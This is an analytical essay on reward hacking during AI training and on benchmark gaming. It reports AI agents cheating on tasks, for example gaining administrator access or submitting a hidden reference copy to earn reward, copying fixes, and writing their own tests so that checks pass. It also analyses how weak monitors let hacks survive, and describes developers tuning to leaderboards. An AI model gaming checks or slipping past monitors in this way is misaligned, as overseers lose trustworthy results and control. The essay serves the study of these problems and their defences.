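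A better monitor raises the threshold. If it catches 80 percent of cheating, cheating is the better option only when w is above 0.79. But on a task the agent knows to be impossible, honest work earns no reward, so cheating remains worthwhile until the monitor catches more than 95 percent of cheating.

A fine on top of the lost reward lowers that requirement. At d = 0.5, a fine just above 0.9 makes cheating worse than giving up, if the monitor never flags honest attempts. The fine must be much larger when the monitor is weak. In Hochberg's main example, the monitor catches only a tenth of the cheating that remains, so the fine must exceed 8.7 times the reward, or 17.4 times if the monitor also flags 5 percent of honest attempts. If it flags honest attempts as often as cheating, no fine is large enough.

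These thresholds assume that training penalises the agent for effort, which many reward functions do not do. Without e and k, the reward is 1 − w for honest work and 1 − d for cheating, so cheating earns more whenever w exceeds d. The threshold in the example would be 0.5 instead of 0.36, which favours honest work more, but the problem on impossible tasks would remain.

### Repairing the flaw

Repair makes cheating worse than honest work at every value of w, whether or not a monitor detects the attempt. Cheating attempts may still take a while to disappear. With a learning rate of 1, the earlier overtaking formula predicts that the odds of cheating on a task the agent knows it can solve fall tenfold in about three steps, because honest work earns 0.75 more reward. On a task it knows to be impossible, the only difference is the 0.05 effort penalty for cheating, and the same fall takes 46 steps.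 If the reward ignores effort, nothing discourages cheating attempts on impossible tasks. This may partly explain why nearly every model in Gui's tests searched for stored fixes that were no longer there.

The repair must also remove every exploit that earns reward, which is harder. Thaman's hardening measures cut hacking by 87.7 percent, but in Beigi and colleagues' study the model moved to the one exploit the researchers had left open. OpenAI reports in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that some still slip through, especially as training tasks become more complex and models more capable. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden copy. It found a way to reach the hidden copy, submitted it as its own work and earned the reward, so training reinforced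 the behaviour.

Another agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular update time, but the interface had no control for setting the time. The agent gained administrator access to the machine, used it to change the time and earned the reward. The task was broken, so closing off administrator access would have left the agent with no way to complete it. OpenAI tries to fix such tasks but says that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem is solvable in the intended way. It also finds cheating hard to define, because developers sometimes want an intelligent agent to find a hidden shortcut.

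### Penalising or discarding flagged attempts

Developers who cannot repair a flaw, or have not found its cause, can still penalize or discard the attempts a monitor flags. Hochberg's model does not cover discarding, but its reward values show how the two responses differ. On a task with w = 0.2, honest work yields a reward of 0.56. Under the penalty, cheating yields 0.45 and declines. If developers discard flagged attempts instead, each unflagged hack still receives 0.95, well above the average, and the flagged ones do nothing to offset it. Cheating therefore still grows, about half as fast as it would without a monitor.

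The difference also shows up in group-relative training. Suppose a group of 16 contains four correct answers, four hacks and eight failures, and the monitor catches all the hacks. If the hacks earn the same reward as failures, each hack has an advantage of −0.56, so training makes hacking less likely. If the developers discard the hacks instead, training does not penalize them.

The researchers who built the LeetCode environment compared the two methods there, using the same Qwen 3 model that Li and colleagues later trained. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of attempts. Without a monitor, it learned to hack within about 80 to 100 steps in every run, and the trained models hacked 79 percent of the time on test problems. The researchers ran each method three times with each of five monitors, for 200 steps per run. Their penalty equalled the reward for a correct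 answer, so a caught hack received the same reward as a failed attempt.

With a perfect monitor, penalties left almost no hacking, and discarding left 0.9 percent. Both methods also produced models that solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Under discarding, however, the models increasingly wrote their own test function alongside a correct solution. The monitor did not count this as a hack, so training kept rewarding it.

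Penalties and discarding differed more clearly in their results when the monitor was imperfect. One such monitor was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It was right about 80 percent of the time when used with penalties, and none of those three runs learned to hack, while one of the three runs with discarding did. Another monitor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was right only about half the time during training. Penalties based on its output still kept hacking low, but two of the three runs with discarding learned to hack.

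### How accurate does the monitor have to be?

A monitor's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would prevent hacking. The researchers simulated a 90 percent accurate monitor by randomly flipping a tenth of the true labels. When they used it for penalties, the model learned to hack in one of three runs, and the average hack rate was 15 percent, worse than with the less accurate probe. Accuracy counts both missed hacks and false alarms, but only missed hacks let cheating earn a reward. Claude Haiku caught about 85 to 95 percent of hacks, so most of its errors were false alarms. The researchers suggest that the probe may also have picked up early signs of hacking.

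The failed run with the 90 percent monitor illustrates the payoff formula. The monitor caught nine hacks in ten, so a hack earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, still more than the 0.5 for an ordinary failure. The researchers calculate that raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1. They did not test this, and they expect a larger penalty would also do more harm when the monitor flags an honest answer.

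False alarms affected how well the models learned to program. Coding performance correlated with monitor accuracy under both methods, at 0.83 for discarding and 0.75 for penalties. At the same accuracy, models trained with discarding solved 2.3 percentage points more problems (95 percent interval 0.3 to 4.3). Discarding an honest answer only makes the batch smaller, while penalising it teaches the model to avoid something that may have been right. But in one run with discarding, the monitor came to remove more than half of all attempts, and the few hacks it missed then dominated the rest.

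Results varied widely between runs with the same settings. Most runs either avoided hacking almost completely or ended with a hack rate of 40 to 60 percent, so an average such as 15 percent describes none of the individual runs. The hack rate exceeded 20 percent in four of the 15 runs with discarding and one of the 15 with penalties. This difference agrees with the payoff calculation, but it could easily have arisen by chance.

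The runs may also have been too short to distinguish preventing a hack from delaying it. If discarding nine hacks in ten makes hacking grow a tenth as fast, a hack that normally takes over in 80 to 100 steps would need 800 to 1,000. A penalty that keeps a hack rare may also be too weak to remove one that is already common. When Li and colleagues treated caught hacks as failures, even checking every pass did not reliably stop hacking, but their model was already hacking often when the checks began.

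Hochberg's reanalysis of 266 published training runs from another project gives further evidence on the size of the penalty. In those runs, Llama and Gemma models earned a reward for passing a visible programming test and lost some of it when a probe detected signs of deception. The researchers kept other tests hidden. Hochberg counted the runs in which the pass rate on the visible test was more than 30 percentage points higher than on all the tests together, and did the same for 29 more runs from that project with no penalty.

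| Penalty strength | Runs with a gap above 30 points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| 1 | 46 of 86 (53%) |
| 3 | 31 of 90 (34%) |
| 10 | 13 of 90 (14%) |

Larger penalties thus went with less of this behaviour, although a large gap does not prove deliberate cheating. The probe gave low deception scores to the final models of 119 of the 266 runs with a penalty, but 75 of those 119 still had a gap above 10 points. To judge whether a penalty has worked, developers should therefore check hidden tests, or another monitor not used in training, before they trust a fall in the number of flags.

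### Changing what the model learns from a hack

Hochberg warns that penalties can favour cheating that is detected less often, as do Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. Hu and colleagues propose a method called GRAFT, which confines what the model learns from flagged attempts to a separate set of parameters instead of penalising or discarding those attempts. The developers remove these parameters after training. In the experiments, GRAFT could prevent even hacks the monitor had missed, and the model still learned the intended task. Hu and colleagues tested it only with small models and simple monitors.

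Inoculation prompting needs no monitor. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the hack or permits it, then remove the instruction when they use the model. They hope the model learns to hack only when asked. In the LeetCode environment, the researchers tried prompts that made passing the tests the model's sole objective, presented the task as a search for flaws in the tests, or described the loophole.

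The protection was modest and unreliable. After the researchers removed the instruction, some models rarely hacked, while others had learned the hack almost completely. Telling the model to pass the tests and describing the loophole protected best, but it also harmed coding performance the most. Developers can describe a loophole that specifically only if they already know about it, in which case they could usually fix it.

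### Paying for an honest report

None of these methods offers the agent a reward on an impossible task. Rewarding a report does, but the size of the reward and the checking rate have to be chosen together. In the example with r = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, a report yields 0.4 + 0.1w, which exceeds the 0.45 from cheating only when w is above 0.5. Honest work is best when w is below 0.36, so cheating is still the best option between 0.36 and 0.5.

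Checking more reports would widen that range. An agent that is unsure whether a task is impossible cannot be sure its report is true, so each extra check makes reporting less attractive. The table shows what the agent does at other settings, with e, k and d unchanged.

| Payment for a report | Share checked | Works honestly | Cheats | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Any | w below 0.36 | w above 0.36 | Never |
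| 0.5 | 20% | w below 0.36 | w from 0.36 to 0.50 | w above 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | w below 0.36 | Never | w above 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0% | w below 0.29 | Never | w above 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 20% | Never | Never | Always |
| 0.9 | 75% | w below 0.35 | Never | w above 0.35 |

Rewarding reports can encourage false ones, as the fifth row shows. A report on a task the agent knows it can solve still yields 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, more than the 0.70 from solving it, so the agent stops working altogether. A reward of 0.5 for reports prevents this even without checks, but an agent that reports whenever w exceeds 0.36 will still give up on many tasks it could have solved. At w = 0.4, six in ten of its reports are wrong, although none of them are lies.

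Hochberg gives the checking rate at which cheating just disappears without drawing in any more reports than necessary. With u for the payoff from cheating and w₁ for the threshold between honest work and cheating, it is

σ = (r − u) / [r(1 − w₁)].

In the example this is 0.05/(0.5 × 0.643), or about 15.6 percent. The formula would be hard to use in practice because u depends on how much cheating the monitor misses, which developers cannot measure from the monitor's own flags. The reward for a report also has to exceed u, so with a weak monitor, developers have to reward a report nearly as much as a solution. They then have to check far more reports to keep the agent working.

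The model also assumes that checks never make mistakes. This is plausible for the coding agent's repository tasks, because the developers already have the human fix and can refute a false claim that none exists. For an open-ended research task, showing that no solution exists could take more work than the task itself. Another problem arises when the agent is too weak for a task. It is honest when it says it cannot do the task, but the formula rewards that statement only if nobody could solve the task legitimately, so a check would remove the reward.

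The timing of the reward for reporting can also matter. Hochberg simulated training with a very small neural network that used the same parameters for every task. When the penalty and the reward began together, 50 of 100 runs were still cheating on impossible tasks after 8,000 updates, even though reporting earned more reward. With a separate policy for each type of task, only 4 of 100 runs were still cheating. With Adam, a common training algorithm, the shared network failed in all 50 runs. When the reward was introduced before the penalty, 98 of 100 runs ended in reporting.

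A likely reason is that 70 percent of the simulated tasks were solvable. Reporting earned less reward than honest work on those tasks, so training made it rarer, and in a shared network it became rarer on the impossible tasks too. The network learned to cheat on the impossible tasks before it had reported often enough to learn that reporting was worthwhile there. A language model also shares its parameters across tasks, but it is much larger and starts with many learned habits, so its failure rate could be very different.

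### What OpenAI now rewards

In the July 2026 incident described earlier, most of the tasks on the agents' message board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In *What Happened*, the blogger thezvi says one of OpenAI's failures was giving its models impossible tasks in training with no way to earn a reward by pointing out the error. OpenAI now wants agents to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is corrupted, broken or impossible. It is expanding its use of graders that reward these responses, as well as correctly identifying a broken task, and that judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it did.

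This resembles the combination of penalties and rewarded reports in Hochberg's model, if the graders also lower the reward when they detect cheating. The word "correctly" implies that OpenAI checks the reports, but the announcement doesn't give the size of the reward or the share of reports checked, and the outcome in the model depends on both. Requests for clarification are probably harder to check than claims that a task is broken, because almost any difficult task has some detail an agent could reasonably ask about.

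An approved way to report a broken task may not be enough to prevent cheating. Vaid's agents had one, yet nearly all GPT-5.6 Luna agents copied a cheat they had seen accepted. But reporting earned them no payment, and Vaid tested models whose training was already finished, so the result does not show how models would behave if training rewarded reporting.

OpenAI still uses penalties. Its plan after the incident includes adding reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour throughout reinforcement learning, and training models to be more honest about their actions and possible failures. But according to Hochberg, attempts flagged by OpenAI's misalignment monitors keep their rewards and stay in the training data, because the company does not want to train its models against those monitors. Cheating that only those monitors detect therefore continues to earn its full reward until the developers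 find and fix the flaw that allows it.

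## How do developers raise a benchmark score by tuning to it?

A developer who wants a higher benchmark score can build a better model or tune the existing one to the benchmark. The payoff formula applies to this choice too, with the risk of public exposure replacing the risk of an audit and the loss of trust replacing the fine. The table lists four ways to tune, from least to most expensive. The order is approximate because developers rarely publish these costs.

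| Route | Cost to the developer | Risk of exposure | Does it break a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave flaws in the scorer for the model to exploit | None | High if outsiders can read the model's logs | Disputed |
| Test many private variants and publish the best | Low, since spare variants usually exist | Moderate | Depends on the leaderboard |
| Train on the test items | A short extra stage of training | Low while the training data stay private, but very damaging | Yes |
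| Train on the same kind of task | High, since it takes a lot of new data | Little to expose | No |

### Training on the test items

Many benchmarks publish their questions and answers. If a developer adds these to the training data, the model can recall answers it could not have worked out. *BAITBENCH* notes that this practice is often called the cardinal sin of machine-learning evaluation.

Developers can also tune to a benchmark by accident, because copies of its questions circulate on the web. Careful developers check their training data for these copies. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. *BAITBENCH* points out that a search for identical text alone would miss paraphrased test items.

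Outsiders can seldom check whether a model was trained on a benchmark's test data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that most models come with no public figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that outsiders cannot measure it without access to the training data. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, recount that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and then advertised its o3 model partly on its FrontierMath score. OpenAI and the benchmark's developer kept the funding secret until o3's release. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal, and outsiders had no way to tell whether OpenAI kept it.

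In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) built a family of French and English language models that scored below most rivals on benchmarks. They then openly trained a version called Garlic on a mixture of ordinary text and benchmark test sets to see what would happen. For the eight-billion-parameter model, this last stage covered 100 billion tokens (word fragments), about 2.5 percent of its training.

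The table compares Garlic with Pepper, a version trained on the training questions from some benchmarks but not on their test questions. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag questions require choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text.

| Parameters | ARC-Challenge: Pepper | ARC-Challenge: Garlic | HellaSwag: Pepper | HellaSwag: Garlic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
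| 1.5 billion | 38.8% | 39.1% | 51.8% | 53.5% |
| 8 billion | 54.9% | 59.2% | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| 24 billion | 55.9% | 70.9% | 75.6% | 88.3% |

The smallest model gained almost nothing and the largest gained 13 to 15 points. *The Contamination Paradox* says that how much of a test set a model memorises depends on its number of parameters and on how much memorising reduces its training error, which could explain differences like this. The paper also cites evidence that leaked questions have little effect on models trained on a very large amount of text for their size. Both explanations fit the Gaperon models, since the smallest was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter and the largest on only about 83. The share of test data may also have differed between the three models.

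Godey and colleagues varied the share of test data in the eight-billion-parameter model's training mixture. The share had to reach 16 percent before the model's average score matched that of Qwen-2-7B, a strong model of similar size. Larger shares brought diminishing gains. Even at the higher shares, when the model saw the same test items hundreds of times, it still got some wrong. They suggest that the ordinary text in the mixture kept it from memorising everything. Above 75 percent, the model did memorise the items, but its scores collapsed if the test prompt's wording differed even slightly from the training format.

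Testing Garlic on benchmarks it had not seen did not reliably expose its training on test items. When test data made up 16 percent of the mixture, Garlic scored 56.3 percent on CareQA, a set of medical questions left out of the mixture, while Pepper scored 39.4 percent. On three other unseen benchmarks, the differences ranged from −0.7 to +1.5 points. A developer who trained on test items could therefore point to good results on some new tests.

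The damage appeared in the model's writing, which another language model judged by rating its continuations of short children's stories from 1 to 5. As the share of test data rose to 50 percent, scores for coherence, style and originality each fell by about half a point, while grammar hardly changed. Part of this decline may have another cause, because the comparison model had also skipped an intermediate stage of 400 billion tokens that contained benchmark training questions.

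Godey and colleagues also found that leakage can increase unintentionally. Some of the automatic filters developers use to pick out high-quality web pages give leaked benchmark questions very high ratings, so filtering can increase the share of test items in the data.

### Training on the same kind of task

The gain on CareQA may have come from practice with multiple-choice questions, which would help on any test in that format. Developers can give a model this practice without using any test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define it as using knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training, and they do not consider it malpractice.

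Some researchers publish their methods for tuning to benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a system that ranks web documents by their similarity to more than 14,000 benchmark examples. Developers can then train on the highest-ranked documents. Even these score only about 0.5 for similarity to the nearest benchmark example, where 1 is a perfect match, so the system mostly finds related text rather than copies.

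Tuning to a benchmark can still be hard to distinguish from training on its test items. Branford and Kraft mention a widespread assumption that developers choose training examples that closely resemble the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug fixes. They argue that, if so, the effect is similar to memorisation.

Unlike memorising answers, this kind of training can make a model better at the task. A model that has practised fixing bugs may well fix more bugs for customers. But it makes models hard to compare, since one may score higher only because it has practised more. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, newer models appeared to score higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for training on the test task, old and new models followed the same trend.

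One remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training before comparing scores, an approach now called train-before-test. The shared training should close most of the score gap between two models that differ only in how much they have practised, but it should not close a gap that comes from better reasoning or wider knowledge.

The approach needs suitable training data, which many benchmarks lack. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) point out that AIME, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark, has no official training set, and that the data supplied with MMLU are largely reading comprehension. When they trained one small Qwen model on 1,000 examples, its accuracy on the MATH-500 problems varied by more than 16 percent depending on where the examples came from.

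Wang and Heckel propose a version that needs only one labelled example. In the first stage, the model learns the expected format through reinforcement learning on that example. In the second, it trains on the benchmark's questions without the answers. It attempts each question many times and is rewarded for the answer that most of its attempts reach. To check that the model was not just fitting those questions, they trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves.

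They applied this to a seven-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and to several versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. According to the original papers, the fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher on average. The gap almost vanished after all the models received the same preparation. One exception, a version trained on the output of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead.

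Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. But the preparation is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training some of the fine-tuned versions had already received, so it may instead have given the original model the same skill. In that case the gains were real but easy to reproduce. Either way, a customer who can fine-tune a model would learn little from the initial 27-point difference.

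Giving every model the same preparation also cannot correct for every kind of tuning. A model that had memorised the test answers would probably keep its lead, because the preparation would not give other models those answers.

### Publishing the best of many variants

A developer can also raise a score without training the model further, by testing several variants and publishing the highest score. Every benchmark score contains some noise, so even if the variants are equally good, the highest score will usually be above their true level.

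Suppose that every variant deserves a score of 1,200 and that noise has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the noise follows a bell curve, the expected highest score is:

| Variants tested | Expected highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 |
| 5 | 1,212 |
| 10 | 1,215 |
| 27 | 1,220 |
| 50 | 1,222 |

None of these variants is better than the others. Most of the benefit comes from testing the first few, so a developer who tests 10 gets about two-thirds of the benefit of testing 50.

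Developers were able to tune their models to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard then estimates each model's strength from all the votes, much as chess ratings do. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these contests and found that some companies had tested unreleased variants under hidden names, with no obligation to publish the scores. Between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none.

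Several of the researchers behind the paper work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they tested the effect with its models. They submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, also submitted by the researchers, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. These scores were the extremes they observed, so the second gap may overstate the usual difference.

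LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly replies that the identical copies' scores do not differ meaningfully, because their margins of error overlap. With margins of about 21 points on either side, the scores of two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But the reply does not answer the objection, because a company allowed to keep only the higher score would still have gained places by luck.

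The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated testing 20 variants and found a gain of about 50 points. The operators estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. They were responding to an earlier version that showed a gain of about 100 points.

Much of this disagreement concerns what counts as a distortion. In the technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators distinguish noise from real differences between variants. They simulated identical models, so their figure covers only noise. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than noise would produce. That spread could come from true scores with a standard deviation of 25 points and noise with a standard deviation of 10. About 43 of the 50 points would then reflect voters' real preference for the chosen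 variant, and only 7 would be luck.

The operators see nothing wrong with the 43 points, because they think a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is reasonable if the variant that wins on Chatbot Arena is also the best for other purposes. Singh and colleagues point out that candidate models often excel at different tasks, so a company that chooses by Arena score may give up quality elsewhere. A company with many attempts can also overtake a company with better models but only one attempt. Meta hasn't published its private scores, so nobody outside the company can say how much it gained.

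Scoring a variant only on new votes removes the effect of luck, but not the advantage of having chosen a variant that suits Arena voters. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, LMArena planned to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. A developer who tested exactly 10 would avoid the label. If the leaderboard pools old and new votes, adding 2,000 to an original 3,000 would leave three-fifths of the bias from luck, or about 7 of the 11 points.

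It is also unclear whether private testing broke a rule. Singh and colleagues call the practice an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena says it published its policy in March 2024, any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and it helped Cohere test nine. It has also said it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison found this disappointing because a company can still choose which model to release after seeing all the scores.

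Meta may have gone further with Llama 4 by using different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the team had done this and that the results "were fudged a little bit." A customer who picks one of those models cannot expect it to match all the published scores.

### Access to the leaderboard's data

Developers also receive visitors' questions through each variant they enter on Chatbot Arena, and can use them for training. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the questions rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 percent. This was partly because some models appeared more often than others. On its busiest day,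 a Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 percent of contests, compared with 3.3 percent for the start-up Reka. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

Part of the dispute over these shares is about definitions. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8 percent for open-source models and gave 40.9 percent instead. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models, at 8.9 percent, separately from models that only have downloadable weights. Together, the two groups make up 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's figure.

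Arena data are useful to developers because visitors' questions recur. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January 2025. To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of Arena data in the training data. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the leaderboard. Another language model judged each version's answers against those of a Llama model.

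| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge slipped slightly, so the gain was specific to Arena-style questions. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is not the leaderboard, since its questions never change and no humans vote. Singh and colleagues reply that its results have a 98.6 percent correlation with the leaderboard's rankings. However, that figure is for models in general, and the correlation could be weaker for a model tuned to this kind of question, especially if the tuning improves its results more with the judge model than with people. The experiment therefore shows that Arena data are valuable, but not how many leaderboard points they would add.

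### Leaving flaws in the scorer

Finally, if the model finds a flaw in a benchmark's scoring program on its own, the developer can publish the score without checking how the model got it.

In April 2026, an agent built by a team at the University of California, Berkeley scored 100 percent on six well-known agent benchmarks, about 98 percent on a seventh and 73 percent on an eighth, all without solving a task (Buntz, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, 2026). *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates the attack by directing a coding agent to study a benchmark's scoring, list its weaknesses and build a working exploit. The system reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, covering programming, web browsing and office software, and found 219 separate flaws. Many of these flaws arose because the benchmark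 did not properly separate the agent's work from the program that graded it.

The exploits had to run through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during a test. A real model could therefore have used them, but the demonstration does not show that any did. NIST found that successful cheating was rare in the SWE-bench Verified logs it searched.

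Other models have relied on such flaws much more. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4 percent on SWE-bench, but according to Wang, Li and colleagues, the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the original fix from the project's history. If it would have failed all of those tasks without copying, its score would have been about 61 percent. The claimed score doesn't show whether the developers knew about the copying, so it is hard to call the practice a breach of the rules, even though the score is as misleading as one from leaked answers.

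Exploiting a flaw in the scorer does not improve a model's general ability. If the developer's training environments have the same flaw, the model may learn to exploit it and then do the same kind of thing in customers' work.

Benchmark designers can prevent much of this. Wang, Li and colleagues had their system alternate between attacking a benchmark and repairing it. On four benchmarks without fundamental design faults, the share of tasks open to exploits fell from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent. In two of the four, the system could find no exploitable tasks after at most three rounds.

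### Does tuning show up in the scores?

If developers tune heavily, models should do better on the benchmarks that developers advertise than on those they ignore. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this with a method that places many benchmarks on a common scale. They assume that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

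They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever reported a score on it. To compare benchmarks of similar difficulty, they kept only those created since 2024, which left nine optimized-for benchmarks and ten others. They then estimated each model's capability separately from each group. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks, which is about two and a half months of progress at the rate above.

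To test whether chance could explain the gap, they repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random groups and recorded how often the gap was at least as large. They repeated the test using different benchmarks to set the scale. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, so they found no statistically significant evidence that developers had tuned to the reported benchmarks or chosen which scores to report.

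If tuning had inflated the reported scores of most models by a year's worth of progress, the test would almost certainly have detected it. It could have missed smaller effects. An average p-value of 0.22 suggests that the gap would have needed to be around 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to count as significant. A gap that size would be enough to change the order of the leading models, since Ho and colleagues place the top ten within about 0.2 units of one another.

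The test also averages over all the models, so if one developer in ten inflated its models by 0.5 units and the others did nothing, the average gap would be only 0.05. Ho and colleagues had also left out models heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, because such models would distort their capability estimates. Leaving them out suits the main purpose of the work but removes some of the clearest cases of tuning from the test.

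Some forms of tuning would raise scores on both reported and unreported benchmarks. Practice on programming tasks helps with any programming benchmark, and Garlic improved on an unseen medical test. Comparing the two groups therefore measures only the part of the benefit that is limited to reported benchmarks. The comparison is also less clear because a benchmark counts as reported for every developer once any developer has published a score on it.

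The result also provides little evidence about private variants. The study did not include Chatbot Arena, and Epoch AI, the research group that conducted the study, ran some of the benchmarks itself. A variant that a developer prepared only for its own announcement would not have affected the scores from those runs.

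## How much of a leaderboard must be tuned to reach the top, and when does it pay?

Many leaderboards combine scores on dozens of tasks, so a developer who wants first place has to choose which tasks to tune to. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as election rigging. The models are candidates, and each task is a voter that ranks them by score. Training on a task's data is like bribing that voter, for a fixed price, to move the developer's model up the list while keeping the other models in the same order. Election theorists call this shift bribery.

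### A four-task example

Suppose a leaderboard averages scores on four tasks, and a model is 20 points behind the leader on each. Training on a task raises the model's score on it by 40 points and costs 1, 2, 4 or 8 units, with a different cost for each task.

The model is 80 points behind in total, and training on a task gains it 40 points. Training on any two tasks therefore ties for first place, and training on any three wins. The two lowest-cost tasks have a total cost of 3, and the three lowest-cost tasks have a total cost of 7. Gordienko and colleagues count a tie for first place as reaching the top, so the minimum cost by their definition is 3.

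If the tasks cost the same but the gains differ, the developer should tune the tasks with the largest gains first and stop once the total gain covers the deficit. Gordienko and colleagues prove that this requires the fewest tasks. If both costs and gains differ, choosing the tasks is a knapsack problem, which ordinary software solves quickly for a few dozen tasks.

### How many tasks real leaderboards would take

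Gordienko and colleagues calculated the smallest number of tasks each model would have to be tuned on to reach the top of two real leaderboards, one with 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and one with 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. They compared four ways of combining the task results. The mean and the median use the scores directly. Mean win rate takes the share of models that a model equals or beats on each task, then averages these shares. Under pairwise majority, the top model must equal or beat each rival on at least half of the tasks.

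The table gives the number of tasks that the median model would have to train on.

| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

A simple calculation suggests why mean win rate demands so much more. Suppose a model has the same score s on every task, training raises a score to 1, and the leader's average is L. The share of tasks the model must train on is

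(L − s) / (1 − s).

The same formula holds approximately for win rates when there are many models. In an invented example, an ordinary model answers 50 percent of questions correctly and beats half of its rivals, while the leader answers 75 percent correctly and beats 96 percent of its rivals. To match the leader, the ordinary model must be tuned on half of the tasks under averaging and 92 percent of them under mean win rate. The leader's win rate can be close to the maximum even when its accuracy is far from perfect, so a challenger has to be near the top on almost every task.

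Most of the models behind these medians have no realistic chance of first place. The developers with the strongest motive to tune are already close to the top, and the choice of rule makes less difference for them. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 of the 4,507 models could reach the top by training on five tasks or fewer under averaging, compared with about 22 under mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could do so under averaging, including the current leader, and only the leader could under mean win rate.

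### Why a hard problem protects little

Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the cheapest set of tasks under mean win rate is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The difficulty comes from having to overtake every rival with the same set of tasks. Suppose a model earns one point on each task for every rival it beats, which gives the same ranking as mean win rate when no scores tie. If training lifts the model past three rivals on a task, it gains three points and each of those rivals loses one. That closes the gap by four points with those three rivals and by three with everyone else. So the best task for catching one rival may not be the best for catching another. If the leaderboard averages scores instead, a trained task helps equally against all rivals, so the developer only has to catch the leader.

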